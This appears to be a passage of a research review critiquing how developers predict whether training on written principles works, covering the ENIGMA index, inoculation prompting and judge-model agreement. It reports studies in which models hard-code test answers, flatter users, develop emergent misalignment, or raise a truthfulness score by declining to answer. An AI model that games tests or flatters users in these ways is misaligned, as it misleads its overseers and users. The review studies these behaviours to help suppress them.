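| Format reward plus noise | – | 82 (18.3%) | 277 (33.9%) |
| ENIGMA, first contrast set | 0.715 | 106 (23.7%) | 196 (24.0%) |
| ENIGMA, rewritten contrast set | 1.959 | 92 (20.5%) | 410 (50.2%) |

Seneque and colleagues point out that only the high-index run improved on both benchmarks. They think the model in the low-index run learned surface features that helped it with science questions but made it less truthful, and they call this "style over substance". They infer from the noise run that GRPO needs some variation in rewards to learn at all, but that the model becomes more truthful only if the variation carries information about the principles. They regard the results as empirical validation of the index.

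The researchers acknowledge that they used one small model, one dataset and one set of human-written principles, and they left larger models and the systematic writing of contrast principles to future work. They also say they chose the benchmarks mainly to check the link between their measurements and performance, not to show the best the method could do. In these experiments, the high-index model beat both comparison runs on both benchmarks, but that result tests ENIGMA against simpler training. Only the comparison between the two ENIGMA runs tests the index.

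### How could the opposites have affected training?

The index could have predicted the difference between those two runs only if the contrast principles influenced training, and the published description includes no way for them to do so. Each training prompt contained one wanted principle. The bonus compared that principle with two others drawn from the same nine wanted principles, and the association loss compared prompts that all contained wanted principles. Seneque and colleagues used the contrast principles to compute the index beforehand, yet they say the two runs' configurations differed only in which set of contrast principles was used.

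The training software may have used the contrast principles in a way the paper does not describe. That would be natural, since SAMI trains on both principles and their opposites. In the experiment with varied summary styles, Fränken and colleagues picked two principles for each text and chose at random whether to use each principle or its antithesis. If ENIGMA did something similar, the two runs did train on different material, and the training code would show it.

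The other possibility is that the runs differed only by chance. Two training runs with identical settings can produce different models because the software samples responses at random and may shuffle the questions differently. Seneque and colleagues mention "standard seed variability" but give no figures for it and list one result per condition. The gap of 214 questions on TruthfulQA is about eleven standard errors, far more than the choice of test questions could explain, but the standard error doesn't include variation between repeated runs. Repeating one of the conditions several times would show whether a difference of 26 percentage points is unusual for a model this small.

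Even if the contrast principles entered training, a high index would not obviously lead to more learning. In a contrastive loss, the push on a response's own score is proportional to 1 minus its share of the likelihood. A response with 95% of the likelihood under its own principle gets a push of 0.05, and one with 40% gets 0.60. The index is highest for opposites that the model can already tell apart, which leave it little to learn. More difficult opposites might give it more to learn, provided that it has at least the weak initial connection that SAMI requires.

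Two runs are too few to establish that the index predicts training results. Any two measurements that differ between the runs will correlate perfectly, and an index with no predictive value would rank the runs correctly half the time. The index ranked them correctly on TruthfulQA and incorrectly on GPQA. The GPQA difference is 14 questions, or about 1.1 standard errors, so it is closer to a tie than to evidence against the index.

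The experiment also doesn't compare different principles, or different wordings of one principle, which is the comparison that matters most to developers drafting a constitution. They want to know which of the principles or wordings they are considering a model will learn. Both runs used the same nine principles in the same words, so even a large, repeatable difference between them would show only that the choice of opposites matters, not that the index can pick out a good principle.

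### Refusals on TruthfulQA

The evidence for the index is the gain of 99 questions on TruthfulQA, but a model can make such a gain by declining to answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. For that reason, the paper also measures whether answers are informative. The best model it tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but answers that were both truthful and informative to only 21%.

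Seneque and colleagues report only an automatic truthfulness score based on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. A response counts as correct if it is more similar to one of the listed true answers than to any of the false ones. A copy of the scoring code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face adds "I have no comment." to the true answers for every question that lacks it, so a model that always gave this reply would score 100%.

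Refusing about one question in five would be enough to produce the whole gain. Suppose the high-index model refused a fraction r of the questions at random and was no more truthful than the starting model on the rest. Its score would be r + (1 − r) × 0.381, which reaches the published 0.502 when r is 0.196. The paper quotes only one answer from this model in the tested format, to the question about watermelon seeds, and that answer is a refusal. Without the reasoning tags, the same model gave the true and useful answer that eating the seeds is generally harmless, so it had not lost the ability to answer. Counting the refusals in the existing outputs would show whether they account for the gain, without any further training.

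### GPQA scores below guessing

Each GPQA question has four possible answers (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, 2026), so guessing would get about 112 of the 448 right. Every model in the experiment scored lower, including the low-index run, which got 106. The starting model got 61, more than five standard deviations below the score expected from guessing, which is too low to be explained by bad luck on hard questions.

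A more likely cause is the form of the answers. In this version of the test, the model writes free text and a program looks for the chosen option. A rambling or noncommittal answer gets no credit, even when the model would have guessed correctly. Training that rewards a tidy answer between tags could therefore raise the score towards 25% without teaching the model any science. This may explain most of the rise from 61 to 92 or 106. However, the format-only run gained just two questions, which suggests that the format reward had to be combined with something else to produce a sustained gain.

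Adding random numbers to the format reward raised the score from 61 to 82, two thirds of the improvement in the high-index run, and the remaining gap of ten questions is within sampling error. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews experiments in which random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics benchmark for models from the Qwen-Math family. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute the gains to test questions that the models had already memorised, and others to a side effect of the rule that caps the size of each update. Whatever the cause, scores on a reasoning benchmark can rise even when the reward contains no information about the task, let alone about a written norm.

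### Measurements at the end of training

Seneque and colleagues also claim that a higher index goes with steadier training. They recorded several measurements at step 2,000. The row and column scores are association scores for the model's own responses, with two competing candidates. They are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Run | Spread of rewards | Size of updates | Row score | Column score | Row minus column |
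|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format reward only | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.019 | −0.133 | 0.114 |
| Format reward plus noise | 0.50 | 2.28 | 0.008 | −0.009 | 0.016 |
| ENIGMA, first contrast set | 0.029 | 1.19 | 0.102 | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| ENIGMA, rewritten contrast set | 0.021 | 1.43 | 0.094 | −0.046 | 0.140 |

The high-index run had a slightly smaller spread of rewards but larger updates, so the evidence on steadiness is mixed. A single step is also a poor basis for judging steadiness, which is about how much these numbers vary over the whole run.

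The last column conflicts with the paper's explanation of why the low-index run became less truthful. The paper says this run has the larger gap, which it treats as a sign of surface compliance, but in its own table the high-index run has the larger gap, 0.140 against 0.102. The paper also says that larger gaps go with failures on adversarially worded TruthfulQA questions. It gives no figures by question, and across the four trained runs the pattern is roughly the opposite, since the run with the largest gap has by far the highest TruthfulQA score.

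The low-index run also finished slightly ahead on both association scores. The index might be expected to predict these scores best, since it consists almost entirely of an association measure. Seneque and colleagues reply, in effect, that what a model associates its responses with matters more than how strongly it does so. That could be true, but it is hard to apply here because both runs had the same nine principles to associate with.

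They also compared each model's probabilities for the last token of a response with those of the starting model, using an angle that is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 1.57 when they have nothing in common. The angle was 0.371 for the high-index model and 0.099 for the low-index model. They interpret the larger angle as structured movement towards the principles. But the angle for the format-only run was twice as large, at 0.742, with almost no change on either benchmark, so a large angle alone doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

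The association scores in the table are small. After 2,000 steps of training that directly rewarded association, the high-index model's row score was 0.094 nats, or 0.14 bits, out of a possible 1.585 bits. On average, a response's own principle received about 37% of the likelihood, compared with 33% by chance. Before training, the same kind of score for the same principles was 1.40 bits.

Part of this difference may arise because the researchers scored reference solutions before training and the model's own responses afterwards. But the later measurement also holds the question fixed, and its low scores strengthen the suspicion that the 1.40 bits came mostly from matching solutions to their questions. The two comparison runs, which received no training on association, add to this suspicion because their row scores were also close to zero with the question held fixed. The association margin,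 which makes up nearly the whole index, may have the same weakness.

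## Stating the norm in the prompt and watching what the model does

A developer can test a principle more directly than with a likelihood calculation by stating it in the prompt, sampling responses and measuring the share that show the behaviour it calls for. This share is the principle's elicitation strength. To test the ABC's rule on misleading the audience, the developer could ask the starting model 200 questions about contested events, once with the rule in the prompt and once without, and count the answers that keep the context a reader needs. If 85% do so with the rule and 60% without it, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so 200 questions are enough to show that stating the rule has an effect.

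Elicitation strength is measured on the model's own writing, unlike the likelihood shift on reference answers, which is measured on text somebody else wrote. Measuring how often the model follows the rule both with and without it in the prompt also shows why a rule changed little. A model that complies 95% of the time in both cases was already behaving well, while one that complies 20% of the time in both cannot or will not apply the rule. But the developer needs a reliable way to recognise the behaviour, which is easy for capital letters and hard for misleading omissions.

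The best evidence on whether elicitation strength predicts training results comes from inoculation prompting, a way to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait in its training data. Developers add an instruction to show the trait to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model.

### Why asking for a trait can stop a model learning it

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish maths answers written entirely in capitals. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When each training prompt also said "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

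Like the contrastive loss, fine-tuning pushes hardest on outputs the model gives a low probability, because the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 minus the token's current probability. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.70 with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.98 to 0.30. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals stays strong. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so much of what it learns with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. The instruction weakens the training towards Spanish, so less Spanish carries over. The model may also learn to speak Spanish only when asked.

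Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, put this into a formula. Let b be how strongly the starting model shows the trait with no instruction, e how strongly it shows the trait with the instruction, and d how strongly the training responses show it. If training succeeds completely, it moves the trait from e to d on prompts with the instruction. A fraction k of that change carries over to prompts without it, so the trained model's level there is

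b + k(d − e)

If b = 0.1, d = 0.9 and k = 1, an instruction that elicits the trait at 0.3 leaves the trained model at 0.7 without the instruction, and one that elicits the trait at 0.8 leaves the model at 0.2. An instruction that elicits the trait more strongly should therefore leave less of it after training. To check the assumption about k, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and compared the changes with and without the instruction for eight traits in four training runs. k was close to 1, and somewhat lower where the change was large.

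### How well elicitation predicted the outcome

Wichers and colleagues then tested the prediction on four kinds of data. In the coding data, solutions passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer, a form of reward hacking. In the sycophancy data, the assistant praised users and confirmed their answers to maths problems, and those answers were always right in training. In the restaurant data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings, a spurious correlation that was reversed in the test set. The Reddit data contained replies that were both persuasive and toxic. For each instruction, the researchers measured how strongly it elicited the trait before training and how well the model did after training with it.

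| Trait | Model | Instructions | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mixtral Instruct | 9 | 0.57 | −0.15 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy | Gemma 2B Instruct | 21 | 0.57 | 0.18 to 0.80 |
| Spurious correlation | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 9 | 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Toxic replies | Qwen 2 7B base | 9 | 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.93 |

The paper doesn't state how many instructions went into each correlation, so the counts here come from its lists of training prompts. The intervals are standard approximations based on those counts. They are wide, and the one for reward hacking includes zero. (One of the paper's figures gives that correlation as 0.60.) Still, most of these results average at least five training runs per instruction, so they are far stronger evidence than the Sufficiency Index, which is based on single runs.

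The lists also include neutral and unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English." These neither elicit the behavior nor protect against it, so they can produce a high correlation even if elicitation strength is a poor predictor of which relevant instruction works best. The sycophancy results look somewhat like this. Every instruction that elicited no extra sycophancy failed, but three that elicited a lot of it also worked poorly. One instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. So elicitation strength could rule out the worst candidates there, but was a poor guide to choosing among the rest.

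The effect can be narrow. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise after training, but the model still agreed with wrong answers. A developer therefore has to measure how strongly an instruction elicits the exact behaviour at issue.

Some instructions worked as inoculations without eliciting any reward hacking before training. On Mixtral, an example of a hard-coded solution in the prompt elicited none but was among the better inoculations. On the Qwen 2 base model, no instruction elicited any, so the instructions could not be ranked by elicitation. Yet with two of the four instructions that asked for hacking, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, even though all its training examples were hacks. Wichers and colleagues think the base model showed no hacking before training because it had not been trained to follow instructions. That can't be the whole explanation,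 because the same model gave a correlation of 0.69 on the Reddit data. Perhaps it can continue a "mean and disrespectful" reply without treating those words as an instruction.

Early experiments also suggested that inoculation weakens as training goes on. The researchers suspect that training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. If so, a measurement on the starting model would be less useful for longer runs.

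### Protection from a token that elicits very little

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the English instruction with an invented token. They first trained only that token in the model, using about a thousand pairs of answers, where each pair answered the same request once with the unwanted trait and once without it. They then used the token as the entire system prompt during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards.

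Before fine-tuning, they measured how much each label favoured the bad answer in a matched pair. With y⁺ for the answer that shows the trait and y⁻ for the one that doesn't, the lift of a label c is

lift(c) = [log p(y⁺ | x, c) − log p(y⁻ | x, c)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

Lift is the amount a label raises the log-odds of the reckless answer over the other answer, so any effect the label has on both alike, such as a push towards formal prose, cancels out. An English label like "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." had a lift of 4 to 14 nats, which multiplies the odds of the reckless answer by 55 to more than a million. The trained token had a lift of 0.6 to 1.6 nats on Qwen, a factor of about two to five, and none on Gemma. On OLMo, any one-word prompt, even "thing", had about the same lift as the trained token.

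If lift determined protection, the English label should have worked far better. These are the average danger scores of sports advice given after fine-tuning with no label in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Trained with no label | English label | Untrained token | Trained token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.887 | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.119 |
| Gemma | 0.769 | 0.106 | 0.146 | 0.120 |
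| OLMo | 0.425 | 0.210 | 0.287 | 0.216 |

The untrained token was a copy of "thing", and even that gave most of the protection, probably because half of the training examples in the three labelled conditions were safe answers without the label. A model can learn from such data to associate reckless advice with the label, whatever the label meant beforehand. When Africa and Holmes used the English label without safe examples, the scores were higher, at 0.285 on Qwen and 0.424 on OLMo. The OLMo score was no better than training with no label.

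With a small adapter trained on the same matched pairs, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 71% to 75% of a set of open-ended questions under the English label, up from 5% or less. Across the sports and finance tasks, the average danger score after fine-tuning hardly changed, from 0.126 to 0.123. Directly making the label elicit more misaligned answers therefore brought almost no further protection in this set-up.

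Training the token mattered more on other data. When the unwanted trait was hard-coding test answers, OLMo hard-coded them in 66% of problems after fine-tuning with the untrained token and in 6% with the trained one. On Qwen, four tokens trained by the same recipe led to hard-coding rates between about 4% and 14%, and Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to pick the best one in advance. Another measurement on the starting model was right in four of six cases on the sports and finance tasks, but six cases are too few to distinguish it from guessing. The trained token did little to reduce sycophancy.

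### Single words, and traits that no prompt elicits

Small changes of wording can matter in ways few people would predict, even when the meaning barely changes. Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, starts misbehaving on unrelated questions. Adding "You are malicious." to the training prompts reduced this misbehaviour to nearly zero, while "You are evil." was much less effective.

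In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls. This made GPT-4.1 more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. A training prompt about hating owls prevented this, but a prompt about loving birds did not. An instruction to hate owls should elicit the preference less than no instruction at all, so a prediction based on elicitation strength would presumably have been wrong. The researchers suspect that the model learned to give the word "owl" more weight. A prohibition may work partly through the words it contains, so it is worth testing "Do not mislead" rather than assuming it has the opposite effect to "Mislead".

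An instruction's effect also depends on what the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues taught a model to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." It continued to speak Spanish as Bob. Without the first step, training under the same prompt made the model speak German as Bob too. A few samples from each starting model would have revealed the difference, which could not have been found by analyzing the sentence "You are Alice."

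Prompts barely elicit some traits. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three: answering in a complicated cipher the model couldn't yet write, producing hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions unreliably. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods for suppressing these traits. It worked much better to train the trait into an adapter, attach the adapter with its weights frozen while the model learned the task, and remove it at the end. A randomly initialised adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so the suppression depended on the trait the adapter had learned.

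Riché and colleagues also point out that training with any fixed prompt may make all sorts of behaviour depend on that prompt. This complicates inoculation results, because a trait can fade when the prompt is removed even if the prompt never mentioned the trait. It can't explain everything, since Wichers and colleagues found unrelated instructions much less effective than relevant ones. The irrelevant-text control suggested for the likelihood shift would help here too.

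### Whether the principle stays in the training prompt

For a norm the developer wants the model to learn, the same formula gives opposite predictions depending on what happens to the text. Suppose a model follows a principle in 40% of its answers when the prompt doesn't mention it. Stating principle A raises this to 50%, and stating principle B raises it to 90%. With k = 1 and training that succeeds completely, the formula predicts:

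| | Principle A | Principle B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, principle not stated | 40% | 40% |
| Before training, principle stated | 50% | 90% |
| After training on answers sampled with the principle stated, then deleted | 50% | 90% |
| After training on fixed answers that follow it 95% of the time, with the principle left in | 85% | 45% |

Strong elicitation helps when the developer samples answers with the principle in the prompt and deletes it before training, because the sampled answers are better examples. Kutasov and colleagues cut misbehaviour to about 3% with this procedure. Strong elicitation hurts when the answers come from elsewhere and the principle stays in the prompt, because the model already gives such answers when told to, so training changes its weights little. If the answers come from elsewhere and the prompt never includes the principle, both principles end at 95%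 and elicitation strength doesn't predict the result.

The formula predicts no change when the model writes its own answers under the principle and then trains on them with the principle still in the prompt, because d then equals e. The model can improve only if something, such as a judge or a reward, selects the better answers. Seneque and colleagues kept an ABC principle in the prompt throughout sampling and training, and their main reward checked only the format. If this is right, training on a principle that the model already followed when told to would have changed its unprompted behaviour very little.

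Wichers and colleagues showed both effects with one set of answers. They had GPT-4.1 mini write playful, brief responses. Fine-tuning the same model on them with a neutral prompt taught it both traits. When the training prompts asked for a brief response, the model became almost as playful but hardly any briefer. In a second test with empathetic and playful responses, asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers also tend to be empathetic. Similarly, leaving a principle about impartiality in the prompt might limit what the model learns about accuracy.

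A technique called recontextualization uses both effects. As Africa and Holmes describe it, developers generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model on them under a prompt that permits it. For the ABC's rule, this would mean sampling answers with the rule in the prompt and training on them under a prompt that allows misleading answers. According to the formula, this should help because e, the rate of good answers under the training prompt, is then low. But Wichers and colleagues measured correlations only for unwanted traits in supervised fine-tuning, so the predictions for wanted norms rest mainly on the formula and the small GPT-4.1 mini experiment.

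Anyone testing these predictions also needs a control run on neutral data, because behaviour can drift without any training on the norm. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the probability of naming a particular animal during fine-tuning on data with no preference for any animal. The higher this probability was at the start, the more it fluctuated (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings). A diagnostic could therefore seem to predict how much training changes a behaviour when it only identifies behaviour that is already common and unstable.

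### Predictors read from the model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, may contain information that a count of responses misses. Researchers often compute a trait direction, which is the difference between the average activations under prompts that ask for a trait and under prompts that ask for its opposite. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses five prompts of each kind with 30 questions, which gives 300 activations per trait. The paper monitors training by projecting later activations onto this direction, which gives one number for how far the model has moved towards the trait. To make a forecast, a developer could project the model's activations on the training answers and on its own answers to the same questions, and take the difference.

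Building a trait direction usually depends on eliciting the trait. Riché and colleagues built a type of trait direction called a persona vector. They averaged activations over whole responses and kept only pairs in which one prompt brought out the trait and the other suppressed it. For their three hard-to-elicit traits, no pairs met that standard, so they kept the pairs with the largest gaps in trait score. Adding these vectors to the model's activations during training still suppressed the trait in two of the three cases, so a direction can contain usable information about a trait that the model hardly ever shows.

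Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether activations from before fine-tuning could predict which questions a model would answer badly afterwards. They recorded the activations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on hundreds of test questions, then fitted a statistical model to predict alignment scores from them. It explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores between questions. Fitting it required scores from the fine-tuned models, so the method can estimate results for more questions after a fine-tuning run, but it can't be used to decide beforehand whether the run is worth doing.

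Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the test prompts overlap with the training prompts in the starting model's activations. They found the main directions along which the training prompts' activations vary and calculated how much of each test prompt's activation lay along them. At a middle layer, using 128 directions and the activation at the last token, the overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how closely a test prompt's shift during training resembled the training prompts' shifts. At the final layer, it explained 26%. Random directions explained almost nothing. The measurement predicts changes in activations rather than behavior, but it could show whether training on one kind of question is likely to affect another. For example, Seneque and colleagues could have checked how much their general reasoning questions overlapped with questions about contested news.

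Activations may also be more informative than wording. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied models that had already gone through inoculation. They found that activation similarity predicted better than text similarity which prompts would bring a trait back.

Fine-tuning also moves activations in ways unrelated to the trait being trained. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned one base model separately on each of 24 traits and recorded how its activations on neutral prompts changed. A shift common to all the models made up about half the length of each change. In all 276 pairs of traits, the two changes pointed in broadly similar directions, even when the traits were opposites. Anyone comparing such directions to make a forecast would have to subtract the common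 shift first, and couldn't assume that a principle and its contrast principle move the model in opposite directions.

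## Letting a judge model apply the principle: agreement with people, wording, and adherence after training

In preference training, a principle affects the trained model only through a judge model's choices between responses. Developers can collect these choices before any training and compare them with people's choices between the same responses. The human agreement rate is the share that match. Kyrychenko and colleagues measured this rate for 185 principles, then trained models on some of them and checked adherence one principle at a time.

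### 185 principles and 1,800 conversations

They began with 495 written norms from Anthropic's early constitution, a public consultation, psychological questionnaires about human values, and other sources. After cutting the list to 185, they had a language model rewrite each norm as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". They checked the results by hand and left 88.5% of them unchanged.

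Each conversation had a user's question and two responses, one of which people had preferred. Some conversations came from collections about avoiding harm, some from collections about being helpful, and the rest from general use. The judge was Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. For every combination of principle and conversation, it read three worked examples, the conversation and the principle, then answered A or B.

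The judge agreed with people 57.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Rates for individual principles ranged from 51.1% to 62.5%. With 1,800 conversations, each rate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the principles at the top and bottom of the ranking differ, but those ranked close together may not.

The three principles with the highest rates were about the user's friends and family, such as "helps the user take care of people they are close to", though presumably few of the conversations were about that. The three with the lowest rates were against building a relationship with the user, giving medical advice and giving financial advice. A kind but irrelevant principle probably lets the judge pick whichever response seems better overall, while an instruction to prefer less advice steers it away from responses people like. On the helpfulness conversations,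 "Choose the response that provides the better answer" had the highest rate of all, 68.5%, and it contains no particular norm.

The results lack a baseline for how often the judge agrees with people when it has no principle to apply. Subtracting that baseline from the agreement rate with a principle would show whether the principle brings the judge closer to people's choices or further away. Even then, low agreement is not necessarily a fault. People who write a rule against medical advice know that users often want it, and many readers would prefer a confident, one-sided account to one that satisfies the ABC's rule on misleading the audience.

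### How much the principle's text contributes

To check that the judge could apply a principle at all, Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote 50 examples designed to test ten principles. The judge picked the intended response 90.0% of the time. They then gave the judge the same examples with a principle meant for a different question, and it still picked the intended response 77.1% of the time.

The judge scored 40 points above the 50% expected from guessing when it had the right principle, and 27 points above when it had a wrong one. About two thirds of its improvement over guessing therefore didn't depend on having the right text. The researchers explain that many of the principles also applied to questions written for other principles. The intended responses may also have been better in general. The right text added 13 points on examples written to make the principle relevant, and it presumably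 adds less in ordinary conversations.

Human examiners have a similar weakness called the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in twelve judge models that scored essays on several traits. The correlation between a judge's scores on different traits averaged 0.26 after allowing for real differences between essays. That is a noticeable halo effect, but on the two essay sets that allowed a direct comparison, no judge model showed a stronger one than the worse of the two human raters.

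A judge can also agree with people because of features that have nothing to do with a norm. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested simple models that used only the surface form of two responses. These models reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The datasets differ from those in *C3AI*, but a judge could reach an average agreement of 57.8% while ignoring the principle.

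Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must change its verdict when a small edit alters the relevant quality, and keep its verdict when an edit leaves that quality alone. For the ABC's rule, a developer could take a fair answer about a political rally and delete the one sentence of context that a reader needs. The judge should prefer the full answer. Its verdict should stay the same if the developer reformats the answer without changing what the reader learns.

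Forcing a choice hides a good deal too. Suppose a principle applies to a fraction c of the conversations, the judge agrees with people at rate a on those, and it agrees at rate b on the rest, where it has only general quality to go on. The overall rate is

ca + (1 − c)b

With c = 0.05 and b = 0.57, a principle that matches people's choices 90% of the time when it applies scores 58.7%, while one that matches them 10% of the time scores 54.7%. The scores differ by only four points even though the principles have almost opposite effects.

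In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) avoided this by letting the judge answer "not applicable". They recorded coverage, the share of pairs to which a principle applies, separately from accuracy on those pairs. These are better diagnostics, but they still predicted little about how well a whole constitution would work. When they filtered and rewrote principles to improve both numbers, a judge using the full list matched people's choices 65.5% of the time, up from 64.5%, with a margin of error of about two points on each figure. Principles can be accurate but redundant, and a list doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. With the original principles, a judge reading the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote of the separate principles only 73% of the time.

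### What the odds ratios mean

Kyrychenko and colleagues also compared kinds of wording by labelling each principle as positive (what a response should contain) or negative (what it should avoid), and as describing either a trait or a behaviour. They used a regression to estimate how each label was associated with agreement. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of agreement divided by the chance of disagreement.

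Positive framing raised the odds of agreement by 27% (an odds ratio of 1.27). The researchers describe this as making agreement 27% more likely, but the probability rises much less. At the average of 57.8%, the odds are 0.578/0.422 = 1.37. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.74, or a probability of 63.5%, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. Describing a trait instead of a behaviour had an odds ratio of 0.95, which would lower the rate from 57.8% to about 56.5%.

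Even 63.5% is too high for an average, because the best single principle reached only 62.5%. The regression fits a separate starting level for each conversation, and an odds ratio within a conversation overstates the change in the average across conversations. The effect of positive framing is therefore probably a few percentage points.

The effect may not come from wording. The regression compared different principles, such as one about helping friends and one about withholding financial advice, not two versions of the same norm. The labels also mix wording with content. The researchers classed a principle that favours "control or dominance over people and resources" as negative, although it states what the response should contain. Writing each of the 185 norms in both positive and negative form and judging the same conversations again would separate wording from content without any training.

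### Changing the words and keeping the norm

Weng, Feng and Xie came closer to that experiment with written safety policies. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), they rewrote a policy in several ways, and three people confirmed that certain rewrites kept its meaning. Judge models then decided whether records of AI agents at work were safe or unsafe under each version. A judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened.

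Moving exceptions to the front of the policy flipped 6% to 9% of verdicts beyond that noise for three of the four small judge models. Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" usually had less effect. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one that covered the same risks flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. For a much larger judge model, the rewrites that preserved meaning caused no flips beyond the noise, while the lenient policy flipped 59% of verdicts.

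So a norm's threshold affects verdicts far more than its grammar does, at least with a capable judge. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" on its own changed few verdicts, whereas the lenient policies also replaced phrases like "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". "Materially" is therefore the word to test in the ABC's rule. The results also suggest that small wording effects found with Llama-3-8B may disappear with a better judge.

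Phrasing a norm as a prohibition can still reverse the training signal. In reinforcement learning, developers sometimes use a rubric, a list of criteria in which some items earn a reward and others a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes an instruction never to phrase a penalty item as a prohibition. A truthful answer satisfies "Do not mislead the audience", so a judge that checks whether the item holds would penalise that answer. The penalty item has to name the bad behaviour, as in "The answer misleads the audience". The same norm therefore needs different wording for different training routes.

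### Agreement before training and adherence afterwards

For the training experiment, Kyrychenko and colleagues took 11,230 conversations from a public collection about harmful requests, an average of about 194 for each of the 58 principles in Anthropic's early constitution. For each conversation, the judge chose between two existing responses under one of these principles. They fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B on the choices, and trained a second model in the same way on only 15 of the principles.

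The trained models and the starting model, which served as the baseline, then answered 300 new questions from the same collection. Under each of the 58 principles, Llama-3-8B judged whether the trained model's answer or the baseline's was better. The win rate is the share of questions on which the trained model won, with a standard error of about 0.03. These are some of the published results:

| Principle, shortened | Trained on 58 | Trained on 15 | Among the 15? |
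|---|---|---|---|
| Least threatening or aggressive | 0.627 | 0.633 | Yes |
| No impression of medical authority | 0.620 | 0.633 | No |
| Fewest unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.603 | 0.643 | No |
| Most harmless, helpful, and honest | 0.577 | 0.580 | No |
| Respects the user's rights to work, education and so on | 0.343 | 0.307 | No |
| Most helpful, honest, and harmless | 0.337 | 0.320 | No |
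| Friendly and socially acceptable | 0.257 | 0.233 | No |
| Puts humanity before the assistant's interests | 0.247 | 0.243 | Yes |
| Ethical awareness without condescension | 0.233 | 0.210 | Yes |

The average over all 58 principles was 0.455 for the first model and 0.459 for the second. The judge applied the constitution used to train these models and slightly preferred the model that had not had that training.

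The ranking by win rate also ran opposite to the human agreement rates. In a statistical grouping of the principles, the group about ethics, freedoms and rights had the highest odds ratio for agreement with people, 1.86, but included six of the ten principles with the lowest win rates. The group about neutrality, caution and cultural sensitivity had the lowest odds ratio, 1.39, but included eight of the ten with the highest win rates. The principle on medical caution agreed with people only 51.3% of the time, yet had one of the best win rates.

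How easily a model learns a principle through preference training depends on whether the judge's labels follow a pattern that the model can pick up, and on whether the training responses show the behaviour. The agreement rate measures whether people would endorse the labels, so a high rate doesn't imply that the principle is easier to learn. For example, a judge that always picked the shorter response might agree with people half the time, but a model would quickly learn to write short responses because the labels are so consistent.

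### Why the ranking reversed

The reversal could result mostly from how cautious or forthcoming the answers are. Training on conversations about harmful requests probably made the models more cautious. A judge told to value caution would then prefer the trained model, while one told to value friendliness or moral engagement would prefer the baseline. People often like forthcoming answers, so principles that favor caution would also match their choices less often.

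Two nearly identical principles in the table support this account. The judge had to choose the response that was "most harmless, helpful, and honest" under one and "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" under the other. The trained model won 57.7% of the comparisons under the first and 33.7% under the second. The answers were the same both times, so the 24-point gap must come from the judge, which perhaps gave most weight to whichever adjective came first. The gap is about 60% of the difference between that model's highest and lowest win rates. A win rate therefore does not measure only what the model learned.

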